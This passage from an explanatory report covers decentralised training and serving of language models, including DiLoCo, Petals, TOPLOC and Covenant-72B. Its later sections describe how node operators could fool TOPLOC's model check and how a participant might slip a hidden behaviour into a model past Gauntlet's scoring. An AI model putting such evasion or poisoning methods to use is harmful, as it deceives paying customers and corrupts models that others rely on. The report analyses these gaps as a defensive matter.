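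An ordinary pipeline stops when any node leaves, and it runs only as fast as its slowest node. SWARM assigns several nodes to each group of layers. It sends each batch to whichever node in the next group should finish soonest, so faster nodes get more work. If a node fails, another in the same group takes over its batch. Every few minutes, nodes move from groups with little work to groups with a backlog, and download the weights they need from their new neighbours. Ryabinin and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 32 hours of real node arrivals and departures. In the final hour, the system ran at 89% of the best possible speed when nodes could change groups every five minutes, compared with 45% when they could not change groups at all.

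The main test ran for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud GPUs that the cloud company could take back at any moment, so machines came and went much as volunteers' machines do. The model's error fell much as it did in a comparison run on 128 faster GPUs with ordinary data parallelism. This was good evidence that the method copes with unreliable machines, but the conditions were easier than in people's homes. The model reused each set of weights in 16 layers, so it had only a billion weights but required about as much computing as a normal model with 13 billion. Even then, keeping one of these modest GPUs fully busy took about 320 megabits per second for uploads and 400 for downloads, plus about 100 for other traffic.

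### DiLoCo

The method behind most later runs came from a company with no shortage of data centres. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, all at Google DeepMind, wanted to train one model on several distant clusters. Their algorithm develops federated averaging further. Each node, which can be a whole cluster, does the following:

1. It starts from the shared weights $\theta$.
2. It trains its own copy on its own data for $H$ "inner" steps, typically 500, without contacting the other nodes.
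3. It subtracts its new weights $\theta_i$ from the old ones. The result, $\Delta_i = \theta - \theta_i$, is its pseudo-gradient, the total change from all the inner steps.
4. It averages its pseudo-gradient with those of the other $k-1$ nodes:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta_i$$

5. It takes one "outer" step, in which it uses $\Delta$ like an ordinary gradient to update $\theta$, and goes back to the start.

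Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92 on four nodes. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.08, which average 0.09. Federated averaging would set the weight to 0.91. DiLoCo's outer step uses momentum, so it also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds lowered the weight too, the new value can end up below 0.91. Douillard and colleagues tried several rules for the outer step, and plain averaging did poorly.

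In their main experiment, they took a language model with 150 million weights, which they had already trained for 24,000 steps, and trained it for 64,000 more in several ways. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

| Method | Data used | Exchanges | Computing time | Perplexity |
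|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 1× | 0 | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight nodes, data parallelism | 8× | 64,000 | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight nodes, DiLoCo with $H = 500$ | 8× | 128 | 1× | 15.02 |
| One node, eight times as many steps | 8× | 0 | 8× | 14.72 |

On home connections at 60 megabits per second, the exchanges for data parallelism would have taken 118 days, and those for DiLoCo less than six hours. DiLoCo also produced a slightly better model, but the comparison may overstate its advantage because Douillard and colleagues tuned the outer step and kept the usual settings for the ordinary training. A single node that took all the steps in order did about 2% better than DiLoCo with the same amount of computing.

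Less frequent exchanges also reduced quality a little. Perplexity was 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50, and exchanging more often than every 500 steps brought only small gains. The final result was about the same whether the nodes had similar texts or each had texts on different subjects. Using more than eight nodes hardly improved the model, even though the extra nodes added data and computing power. The largest model in these tests had 400 million weights.

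For DeepSeek v3, an exchange every 500 steps would mean 470 exchanges instead of 235,000. Each would still take 8 days, so the total exchange time would fall from about 5,000 years to about ten.

### Sending fewer bits

Nodes can shorten each exchange by compressing what they send. Quantisation does this by storing each number in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 256 for eight bits. In the four-bit format that Google DeepMind later used for DiLoCo, one bit gives the sign and the other three choose among eight sizes, each double the one before. The rounding is very coarse, but a pseudo-gradient has billions of entries and the nodes average several pseudo-gradients, so many of the errors cancel out.

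Sparsification leaves out most of the gradient's entries. A node can send only the largest entries or a random selection. If it sends a quarter of them, traffic falls to about a quarter, plus the data needed to identify which entries were sent.

Both methods lose information, and the loss can build up if the same small corrections disappear at every step. Nodes prevent this with error feedback. Each node stores the difference between what it wanted to send and what it sent, and adds it the next time. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, $e_t$ is the stored error and $C$ is the compression, the node sends

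$$s_t = C(g_t + e_t)$$

and then stores

$$e_{t+1} = g_t + e_t - s_t$$

Suppose that a node can send only whole numbers, and that the correct change to one weight is 0.4 at each of five steps. With ordinary rounding, the node would send 0 every time and the weight would never change. With error feedback, it sends 0, then 1 (because 0.4 + 0.4 rounds up), then 0, 1 and 0. These add up to 2, the correct total.

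Some methods exploit patterns in the gradient. PowerSGD, one of several that Ryabinin and colleagues list, replaces a large table of numbers with the product of two thin ones. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million entries, while two thin tables, one with four columns and the other with four rows, have only 32,768 in total. Researchers have also tried sending one bit per entry, but according to Epoch AI, nobody has shown that this works at scale. The CocktailSGD experiment combined quantisation and sparsification to adapt existing models with up to 20 billion weights, and SparseLoCo later added both to DiLoCo.

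The savings multiply. The table applies them to DeepSeek v3 on 60-megabit connections.

| Method | Total transfer time |
|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 32 bits per number | 5,000 years |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 10 years |
| The same, with 4 bits per number | 15 months |
| The same, with only a quarter of the entries | 4 months |

Four months is a plausible length for a training run, but no decentralised run up to 2024 came near that size, and nobody knew how much quality a model would lose if it were trained with all three methods at once. Each node would also need room for 2.7 terabytes of weights, at four bytes per weight, and compressing the messages better would not reduce that.

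### Computing while the data travels

In the original DiLoCo, nodes stop and wait while they exchange their pseudo-gradients. They use the network heavily for a short time and then leave it idle for hundreds of steps. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, spread the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanging the fragments at different times. With two fragments and $H = 100$, the nodes still exchange each fragment every 100 inner steps, one after steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other after steps 150, 250 and so on. In a model with 108 layers and three layers per fragment, a node sends only a thirty-sixth of the model at a time.

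The nodes also continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged version arrives some steps later, each node has already changed its own copy, so it mixes the two:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{own}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{shared}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the node would discard the updates it made to that fragment during the transfer, and with $\alpha = 1$ it would discard the other nodes' updates. A value of 0.5 weights both copies equally.

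Douillard and colleagues simulated how fast the links between sites would have to be for the processors to spend 95% of their time computing. For models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second. Streaming DiLoCo, with four-bit numbers, needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second for all three. Larger models didn't need much faster links, because each training step takes longer and leaves more time for the transfer. The simulation ignored the connections inside each site. In real training runs with up to 4 billion weights, Streaming DiLoCo about matched the quality of data parallelism, but these runs normally used only two nodes.

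These speeds are realistic between data centres, but even one gigabit per second is 17 times the typical home upload speed. DiLoCo also needs about two-thirds more memory than data parallelism, because each node keeps the old shared weights and the momentum. In the streaming version, most of this extra data can stay in the computer's ordinary memory until the node needs it. For a model with 100 billion weights, the processors in each node then hold about 20 gigabytes on top of 1,117, so each node has to be a small cluster.

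### INTELLECT-1

In November 2024, the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 nodes took part at once, with a total of 112 H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU of 2023. According to Epoch AI, the run used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and eight-bit quantisation. The streaming version of DiLoCo came two months later, so the nodes still stopped computing for every exchange. They computed for about 38 minutes, then synchronised for about 7 minutes, so they spent 84% of the time computing.

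These times suggest links of about 380 megabits per second, if each node sent the usual two copies' worth of data. Over the same links, data parallelism with 32-bit numbers would have spent 28 minutes on transfers after every 23 seconds of computing. The nodes would have been idle almost 99% of the time, and 38 minutes' worth of computing would have taken about two days, including transfers. On a home connection at 60 megabits per second, even the compressed exchange would have taken 44 minutes.

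INTELLECT-1 was weak for its size. From the test results that developers reported, Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model of the same period with less than a sixth as many weights. Training the smaller model took a similar amount of computation, so it must have been trained on several times as many tokens. INTELLECT-1's performance was therefore fairly ordinary for the computation it used, and the slow connections were probably not the main reason it was weak for its size. This is only one comparison, however, and Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming.

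Prime Intellect approved the contributors in advance, so the run didn't test whether the method could handle false results from strangers. The run used 112 H100 GPUs, eight on each of 14 nodes. Only a company, a laboratory or a very wealthy enthusiast was likely to own a node of that size.

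## Serving language models from many owners' machines, 2022 to 2026

People whose computers were too small to help train a large model could still help run one that somebody else had trained. Inference needs no gradients, so the nodes send far less data than in training. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) puts the data passed between nodes at 24 kilobytes per token for a model as wide as GPT-3. A 100-megabit connection transfers that in about two milliseconds.

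The difficulty is delay, because the model generates one token at a time. In training, the whole text already exists, so all its tokens can go through the layers together. If ten nodes share the layers, a forward pass over a 200-token text takes about ten hops in training, but generating the same text takes about 2,000. A hop between continents can take 50 milliseconds, however small the message is.

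### Petals

In 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, but few researchers had the hardware to run it. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that spreads such a model over volunteers' machines. At two bytes per weight, BLOOM fills 352 gigabytes, or 44 GPUs with 8 gigabytes each. Storing nearly all the weights in one byte each reduced this to 22 GPUs, which halved the number of hops between GPUs and hardly changed the model's test scores.

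Each volunteer's machine, called a server, holds consecutive layers of the model. The user's machine, the client, holds only the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers and back. Servers list their layers and speed in a distributed hash table. A new server takes the layers that slow the network most, and the other servers periodically check whether they should switch too. If all the servers holding certain layers leave, the remaining servers soon take over those layers.

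To pick a route, the client measures the network delay to each server and adds the time the server needs to compute its layers. Suppose two servers hold layers 41 to 70. One is abroad and needs 60 milliseconds for computing and 150 for the network. The other is nearby and needs 150 for computing and 30 for the network. The nearby server is faster overall, at 180 milliseconds against 210, although its GPU is less than half as fast. The client compares whole chains of servers in this way and chooses the one with the lowest total.

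To process a new token, every layer needs some of its results from earlier tokens. Servers keep these in a cache, so only the newest token has to be sent. A server's cache is lost when it leaves, so the client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each part of the chain. The client finds a replacement server and sends it the copy, which the replacement uses to rebuild the cache in one pass. The other servers don't have to repeat any work.

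Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a smaller BLOOM model on four GPUs, making a random fraction of the messages fail. The table gives the speed in tokens per second for a text of 1,024 tokens.

| Messages that fail | Start again after a failure | Keep no cache | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1 in 100 | over an hour for the text | 0.89 | 2.17 |

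A text of this length takes about 4,100 messages. If one in a thousand fails, the chance of sending them all without a failure is under 2%, so a system that starts over after each failure rarely finishes.

For a more realistic test, Borzunov and colleagues ran the full BLOOM model on 14 servers in Europe and North America. The servers belonged to individuals and university labs, had a mix of gaming and workstation GPUs, and were connected at 100 to 1,000 megabits per second. One user got 0.83 tokens per second. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 100-word answer would take nearly three minutes. Someone with a single GPU could instead keep the weights in ordinary memory and load them layer by layer for every token, but the same answer would then take about 12 minutes at best. Borzunov and colleagues considered about one token per second enough for many interactive uses,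 but that seems slow for a chatbot, since people read about four words per second.

### How delay limits speed

In a chain of $k$ nodes, each token makes $k+1$ hops, counting the ones from and to the user's machine. If a hop takes $d$ seconds and all the computing takes $c$ seconds, the number of tokens per second is

$$R = \frac{1}{c + (k+1)\,d}$$

This formula fits the Petals measurements fairly well for short chains. With three servers, a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction should add 0.2 seconds per token. It added 0.21 seconds for BLOOM and 0.20 for Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights. With 12 servers, the delay should have added 0.65 seconds, but it added 0.95. Bandwidth mattered much less. With three servers, reducing it from a gigabit to 100 megabits per second lowered BLOOM's speed from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second.

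Faster GPUs reduce $c$ but not $d$. The next table shows the highest speed, in words per second, if computing took no time.

| Nodes in the chain | 10 ms per hop | 50 ms per hop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| 22 | 3.3 | 0.65 |
| 44 | 1.7 | 0.33 |

A chain of 22 small GPUs on different continents would therefore generate text much more slowly than people read, however fast the GPUs were. If the same GPUs were in one house, with a delay of one millisecond between them, the limit would be over 30 words per second. *Parallax* (2025), a newer system for sharing a model among consumer GPUs, was tested in favourable conditions, on seven machines in data centres with an average delay of 10 milliseconds.

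These limits apply to one user's answer. While one user's token is in transit, the servers can work on other users' tokens. When eight people used a simulated Petals network at once, each lost only about 20% of their speed, so the network produced more than six times as many tokens as with one user. A chain over slow links is therefore better suited to jobs like summarising thousands of documents overnight than to conversation.

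Getting more than one token from each trip also reduces the effect of delay. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the delay per token falls by two-thirds. Data centres already use this method. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) introduces BloomBee, a system designed to reduce communication over the internet.

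In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) use a different kind of model, which starts from random noise and refines a whole stretch of text in one trip through the nodes. They ran a model of this design with 76 billion weights on three machines connected over the public internet, but the weights were random, so the test measured only speed. The models they trained to produce real text were far smaller.

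### One whole model per node

If a node can hold the entire model, it receives the prompt once and sends back the answer as it generates each token. A one-second network delay therefore adds about a second to the response time, whether the answer has ten tokens or a thousand. Each prompt is again a separate work unit, as in volunteer computing, so a node's failure affects only the requests it was handling.

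Such a network still has to decide which node gets which request. *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026) tests a network without a central scheduler, in which nodes forward requests to each other over links with delays of 2, 200 and 1,000 milliseconds. Each request goes to the node that has cached the most of the request's opening text, because that node doesn't have to process the cached part again. This saved time on only some kinds of requests. It also created queues, because a node that had cached the opening text of requests on a topic received nearly all the requests on that topic until its memory filled up and it discarded the text.

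The drawback, as with data parallelism, is that every node needs enough memory for the whole model.

### How much people use these services

Chutes, the inference service on the Bittensor network, is one of the largest such services. Bittensor pays "miners" in its own token, TAO, for running models, and "validators" for scoring the miners' work. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a Swiss guide to the network, reports that each service can have up to 192 miners and 64 validators, and that Chutes receives 9.3% of all newly issued tokens. It also reports that the Opentensor Foundation alone controls the mechanism that adds blocks to Bittensor's blockchain. Customers pay Chutes by card or in tokens, so an AI agent with a wallet could buy inference there too.

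Chutes claimed to process 160 billion tokens a day in the spring of 2026. Own Your Mind, a blog, compared this claim with data from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many model providers and publishes the traffic of each. Chutes' traffic through OpenRouter peaked at about 42 billion tokens a day on 7 February and later fell to about 6.8 billion. Chutes also sells directly to customers, so the claim could still be true, but outsiders can't check that traffic.

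Much of the decline was deliberate, according to Chutes. *From Volume to Value* (Agar, 2026), written for the company, reports that it processed 45% fewer tokens over six weeks, mainly because it stopped serving users who cost more than they paid. A free programme on OpenRouter had used about 20 billion tokens a day, roughly half the February peak. Another 10 billion a day went to some 11,000 people with a free daily quota, and 10 billion more to a private model that cost nine times what it earned. Three or four companies also sent their traffic through a $20 monthly subscription, with up to $6,400 of use on a single account.

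By March, Chutes sold about 7.1 million tokens per dollar, or 14 cents per million. Agar promises "No subsidies" from then on, but this can only refer to the discounts for customers, because miners still received new TAO. Low prices can also come with slow service. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares ordinary and specialised providers of ten open models and finds that the more expensive providers were usually faster, with a median correlation of −0.61 between price and response time.

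By late 2026 the totals were much higher, though still a small part of the market. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) puts the seven companies' combined traffic at 7.5 times its January level. The largest, Venice, accounted for 87 billion of the 226 billion. OpenRouter handled 137 trillion tokens in a week in early September, or nearly 20 trillion a day, and the seven companies' combined traffic was about 1% of that daily figure. The data set's author is not named. A company can also be "crypto-native" without running its models on many owners' machines, so the share that comes from such networks is probably lower.

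Chutes' fleet includes H200s, expensive data-centre GPUs, so its success is weak evidence about home computers. Darkbloom pays people to run models on Macs that would otherwise be idle. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reports that earnings had dropped to $1.23 a day, by the company's own figure. If that is for one Mac that draws 50 watts around the clock, electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost 24 cents a day. The owner would make a small profit, but hardly enough to justify buying a Mac for the purpose.

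In June, BitTorrent (2026) announced a network that runs inference on idle GPUs and checks the results through a blockchain, but it gave no usage figures. Phones are harder to use because their memory is limited. A phone with four gigabytes to spare can hold a model with at most 8 billion weights, at four bits each. BLOOM would need 22 such phones, and the delay would be as bad as in the third row of the table above. Reliable figures on how much AI runs on networks of phones are hard to find.

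### Checking which model ran

A customer who pays for a model with 70 billion weights might get answers from one with 8 billion, which is much cheaper to run. The answers may look plausible. If another machine gives a different answer to the same prompt, that doesn't prove the model was swapped, because GPUs round differently, and a tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it.

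*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) solves this by comparing the numbers inside the model. For each token, the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B outputs a list of 4,096 numbers. After every 32 tokens, the node records the positions and values of the 128 largest, which rounding affects least.

To save space, the node stores the entries as the coefficients of a polynomial. For example, the line $y = 2x + 3$ passes through the value 5 at position 1 and the value 7 at position 2, so the node can store 2 and 3 instead of four numbers. For 128 entries, it uses a longer polynomial in whole-number arithmetic. The record takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of what the full lists for all 32 tokens would need.

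The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass and compares its numbers with the record. Computers store these numbers in two parts, an exponent for the size and a mantissa for the digits. The checker rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

| What the node ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
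|---|---|
| The right model, on different GPUs or software | 28 at most |
| The right model, with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | 67 at least |
| The right model, with a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin | 95 at least |
| A different model | 125 at least |

With the limit at 38, the method made no errors in these tests. The GPU comparison used 400 prompts on each of three models and produced no false alarms in 1,200 answers. The true rate could still be up to about one in 400, which would matter to people running honest nodes in a network that handles millions of requests.

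The checks take little computing time. Making the record adds 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. Ong and colleagues estimate that a 2,000-token answer from the same model would take 23 days to prove with zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system, and another 18 to check. SVIP, which trains a separate small network to recognise a model's internal numbers, is also fast, but it accepts 3% of false answers and rejects about 4% of genuine ones.

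Prime Intellect, the company where most of TOPLOC's developers worked, has used TOPLOC to check work done on strangers' machines. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a checker up to 100 times as fast as the node that wrote the answer. At that speed, checking one answer in ten adds about 0.1% to the computing, whereas BOINC's replication at least doubled it. Nodes can't predict which answers will be checked, and they lose rewards if one fails the check.

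However, TOPLOC has a serious gap, because a node can let a small model write the answer and then run the large model over it once, as the checker does. The record will be correct because the large model processed the text, even though it didn't choose the words. This takes far less work than writing the answer with the large model. The method may also miss small changes to the weights or the prompt, and it can't reliably tell eight-bit arithmetic from the usual 16-bit unless both sides use the same hardware and software. Customers could also cheat by searching for prompts that produce unusual rounding errors and make honest nodes fail.

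### What the node's owner can read

A node that runs the whole model receives the prompt as text, or as tokens that anyone can turn back into text. Encrypting the connection keeps out eavesdroppers, but an ordinary GPU has to process the prompt and produce the answer unencrypted, so the machine's owner can copy both.

Splitting the model across servers gives the prompt only limited protection. In Petals, the client uses a public table to convert each token into a list of numbers, which it sends to the first server. Borzunov and colleagues warn that the servers with the first layers can recover the prompt. These servers can also read the answer, because each new token passes through them before the model can generate the next one. Later servers receive numbers that are harder to turn back into text, but this does not guarantee privacy. For sensitive data, Borzunov and colleagues advise using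 only trusted servers or setting up a private network.

Chutes offers some models in trusted execution environments and marks them in its model list. The company claims that not even the machine's owner can see inside, according to *How a Handful of Idealists Built the World's Largest Open Source Inference*, an article in The TAO Daily, a site for Bittensor's supporters. In March 2026 Chutes also announced end-to-end encryption for prompts. The encryption is much better than sending plain text, but it depends on hardware protections that people with physical access to the machine have broken.

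### Which models can run this way

Nodes need a model's weights to run it, so these networks serve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these were about four months behind the best closed models. Many customers accept that gap. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that open models from Chinese companies account for more than half of OpenRouter's traffic, up from about 2% in mid-2025.

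For people with ordinary hardware, memory is a bigger obstacle than lag. The table shows how much memory the weights alone take up, and how many 24-gigabyte gaming GPUs are needed to hold them at four bits per weight.

| Weights | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176 billion (BLOOM) | 352 GB | 176 GB | 88 GB | 4 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek v3) | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB | 14 |
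| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 21 |

Some of the strongest open models have about a trillion weights. Many are mixtures of experts, but the nodes still have to store every expert. The cache also takes up memory, which Borzunov and colleagues calculate at 9.6 gigabytes for one 2,048-token conversation with a model like GPT-3. A trillion-weight model therefore needs either one server with several data-centre GPUs or more than 20 gaming GPUs. If those gaming GPUs were spread across continents, the network delay alone would limit each user to about one token per second.

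A network could also serve a model whose full weights nobody holds, but someone could keep rejoining under new names until they had collected every part. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which neighbouring nodes regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out, so that parts copied at different times don't work together. Suppose one node multiplies by 2 and the next by 3, so together they multiply by 6. If they change their numbers to 10 and 0.6, together they still multiply by 6, but someone who copied the 2 before the change and the 0.6 after it gets 1.2. The real method uses large tables of numbers instead of single numbers.

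With a change every 30 seconds, the network's responses took 3% longer and its GPUs needed 10% more memory. An attacker who tried to repair a mismatched set of parts by further training needed at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. The tests used models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, and the protection assumes that no group controls more than a small fraction of the nodes. A company that distributed its closed model this way would still have its own copy, so only a model that the network itself had trained could exist without a complete copy anywhere.

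## Open training runs over the internet, 2025 and 2026

Prime Intellect accepted only participants it had approved in advance for its 2024 training run, INTELLECT-1. In the spring of 2025 the company let strangers join its next run, but it gave them a job that needs much less communication than pre-training, the long first stage in which a new model learns to predict text. Since then, two other companies have opened pre-training itself to strangers, and one of the resulting models has 72 billion weights.

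### INTELLECT-2 and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a pre-trained model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or programming tasks. The model writes several answers to each problem and the program marks them. A training step then adjusts the weights to make the successful answers more likely. Most of the computing goes into writing the answers, because a "reasoning" model may produce thousands of tokens before reaching an answer. Writing an answer is inference, so each answer is a separate work unit.

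For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had strangers' machines generate answers and trained the model on machines it trusted. The model has 32 billion weights, which fill 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a node with a 500-megabit connection could download a new version in about 17 minutes. For a 10,000-token answer, the node sends back roughly 40 kilobytes of text and a TOPLOC record of about 80 kilobytes that shows which model generated it. Under data parallelism, the node would have to exchange a 128-gigabyte gradient at every step.

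The nodes also don't have to wait for each other. A model a few training steps out of date still produces useful answers, so training can continue while the nodes download new weights. If a node leaves, the run loses only that node's unfinished answers.

*INTELLECT-2* lists 18 contributors of computing power, most by screen name. Two appear to be Prime Intellect's own researchers, so few outsiders contributed, though each could have supplied many machines.

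It is disputed whether the training improved the model. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 beat QwQ-32B by at most about two points on maths and programming tests, and was slightly worse at following instructions. One of the maths tests, AIME, has 30 questions a year, so each question is worth more than three points. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The run showed that strangers' machines can supply usable answers for reinforcement learning, but it is weak evidence that training on those answers improves a model.

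### Consilience and DeMo

In 2025, the company Nous Research began pre-training Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, on Psyche, its network for decentralised training. Only approved participants could join. The run used DeMo, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights) that Bowen Peng, Jeffrey Quesnelle and Diederik Kingma proposed in 2024.

DiLoCo's nodes exchange a lot of data every few hundred steps, whereas DeMo's nodes exchange a little at every step. Most optimisers use momentum, a running average of recent gradients. In ordinary data parallelism all nodes have the same momentum, but DeMo lets each node keep its own. At every step, the node picks out the strongest patterns in its momentum, using a calculation similar to the one that compresses JPEG images. It sends only those patterns and subtracts them from its momentum. The rest stays there and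 builds up until it is strong enough to send, much as in error feedback.

The early results were poor. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested the model from Consilience's first run after it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. It answered 24.2% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question, so guessing would average 25%. INTELLECT-1 did better on all seven tests with a quarter as many weights. But Lidin and colleagues were testing a competitor's model, and they described the run as still in progress. The scores also don't isolate the effect of DeMo from that of the training text or the other settings.

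### Covenant-72B: sending one value in 64

Covenant AI released Covenant-72B in March 2026. The company trained the model from scratch on 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with the right hardware could take part in the training. The optimiser, SparseLoCo, combines DiLoCo with error feedback and very heavy compression.

As in DiLoCo, every participant, or peer, trains its own copy of the shared weights $\theta$, here for 30 steps, and then computes its pseudo-gradient, $\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$. It adds what it failed to send in earlier rounds, $e_r$, after shrinking it slightly. It then keeps only the largest values (Top-$k$) and rounds them to very few bits ($Q$):

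$$\hat{\Delta}_r = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(\beta e_r + \Delta_r)\big)$$

It sends $\hat{\Delta}_r$ and stores the rest for the next round:

$$e_r \leftarrow \beta e_r + \Delta_r - \hat{\Delta}_r$$

Finally, every peer downloads the messages of all $R$ chosen peers and makes the same update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat{\Delta}_r$$

Covenant AI set $\beta$ to 0.95, so an unsent change loses half its size in about 14 rounds.

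The software applies Top-$k$ separately to blocks of 4,096 values and keeps 64 from each. It sends each of these in two bits. The receiver also has to know which 64 they are, and because $4{,}096 = 2^{12}$, a position in the block takes 12 bits. Uncompressed, each value would take 32 bits, so the compression is

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times (2 + 12)} = \frac{131{,}072}{896} \approx 146$$

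Positions make up most of the message. A more efficient code could in theory reduce each position to 7.36 bits and raise the compression to about 219-fold, but Lidin and colleagues found that such a code took too long to compute.

At this rate, a pseudo-gradient for 72.7 billion weights shrinks from 291 gigabytes to about 2. Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds for everything else, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, had lost seven or eight minutes per round.

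These figures don't fit the connection limits given in the paper, which are 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading two gigabytes would take 145 seconds, and downloading the messages of 19 other peers would take about ten minutes. The times would be much closer to 70 seconds if the limits were in mega*bytes* per second, which are eight times as large. In that case, the participants had connections of several gigabits per second, much faster than most homes have.

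Their computers were not typical of homes either. SparseLoCo is a form of data parallelism, so each peer has to hold the whole model. Training with AdamW, the optimiser the peers used for their local steps, typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.2 terabytes here. Covenant AI therefore expected every peer to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs with about 180 gigabytes of memory each. The record of unsent changes takes up another 291 gigabytes. The software moves it out of GPU memory while the GPUs compute, and moves AdamW's records out while the peer prepares its message. A server with eight B200s costs several hundred thousand dollars, though people can rent one.

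### How Gauntlet scores a contribution

Since anyone could join, some peers might try to collect rewards without doing the training. Covenant AI guarded against this with Gauntlet, its payment scheme. A program called the validator scored the peers and selected which peers' changes to include in each round.

The validator first runs quick checks on every peer, such as whether it is online and has the current weights. It then picks some peers and measures how much each one's pseudo-gradient improves the model. To do this, it runs a small amount of text through the model, applies the peer's change and runs the text again. If the model's error on that text falls, say from 2.500 to 2.496, the peer's score goes up. Results from such small samples are noisy, so the validator combines them over many rounds in a rating system like those used for online games.

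A lazy peer could copy somebody else's change, which would also reduce the error. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the training text. If a peer has trained on its portion, its change should help more with that text than with other text. If the change helps more with random text, the peer gets a negative score. The validator also scales the changes to a similar size, so no peer can dominate the average by sending very large numbers.

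Each round could include up to 20 peers. On average, 24.4 peers submitted changes and the validator used 16.9, so about three in ten submissions went unused because of the limit or because they failed the checks. Each of those submissions took eight expensive GPUs 20 minutes to produce. The spare peers could replace any that dropped out. At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run.

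Unlike replication, this method doesn't need two machines to do the same work, and it tolerates differences in rounding. But it only tests whether a change reduces the model's error on a sample of ordinary text. Someone trying to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, rather than get paid without doing the work, might be able to submit a change that passes this test.

### How good Covenant-72B is

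The table gives some of Lidin and colleagues' results, as percentages of correct answers. K2, from the research group LLM360, has 65 billion weights. K2 and Meta's Llama 2 were both trained in data centres.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
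| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B is much better than INTELLECT-1 and roughly as good as the two data-centre models. By the usual formula, its training took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 57% of what Llama 2 took. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, two years and eight months before Covenant-72B. Developers learned a lot about choosing training text in that time, so a model trained in a data centre in 2026 could probably also have beaten Llama 2 with less computation.

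The lead on MMLU also depends on the last 1.3% of the training text. For this phase, Covenant AI switched from ordinary web pages to higher-quality material, about a quarter of it instructions and responses. Covenant-72B's MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while its scores on several easier tests fell slightly. Many developers now finish training this way, but without this phase the model would have scored below both K2 and Llama 2.

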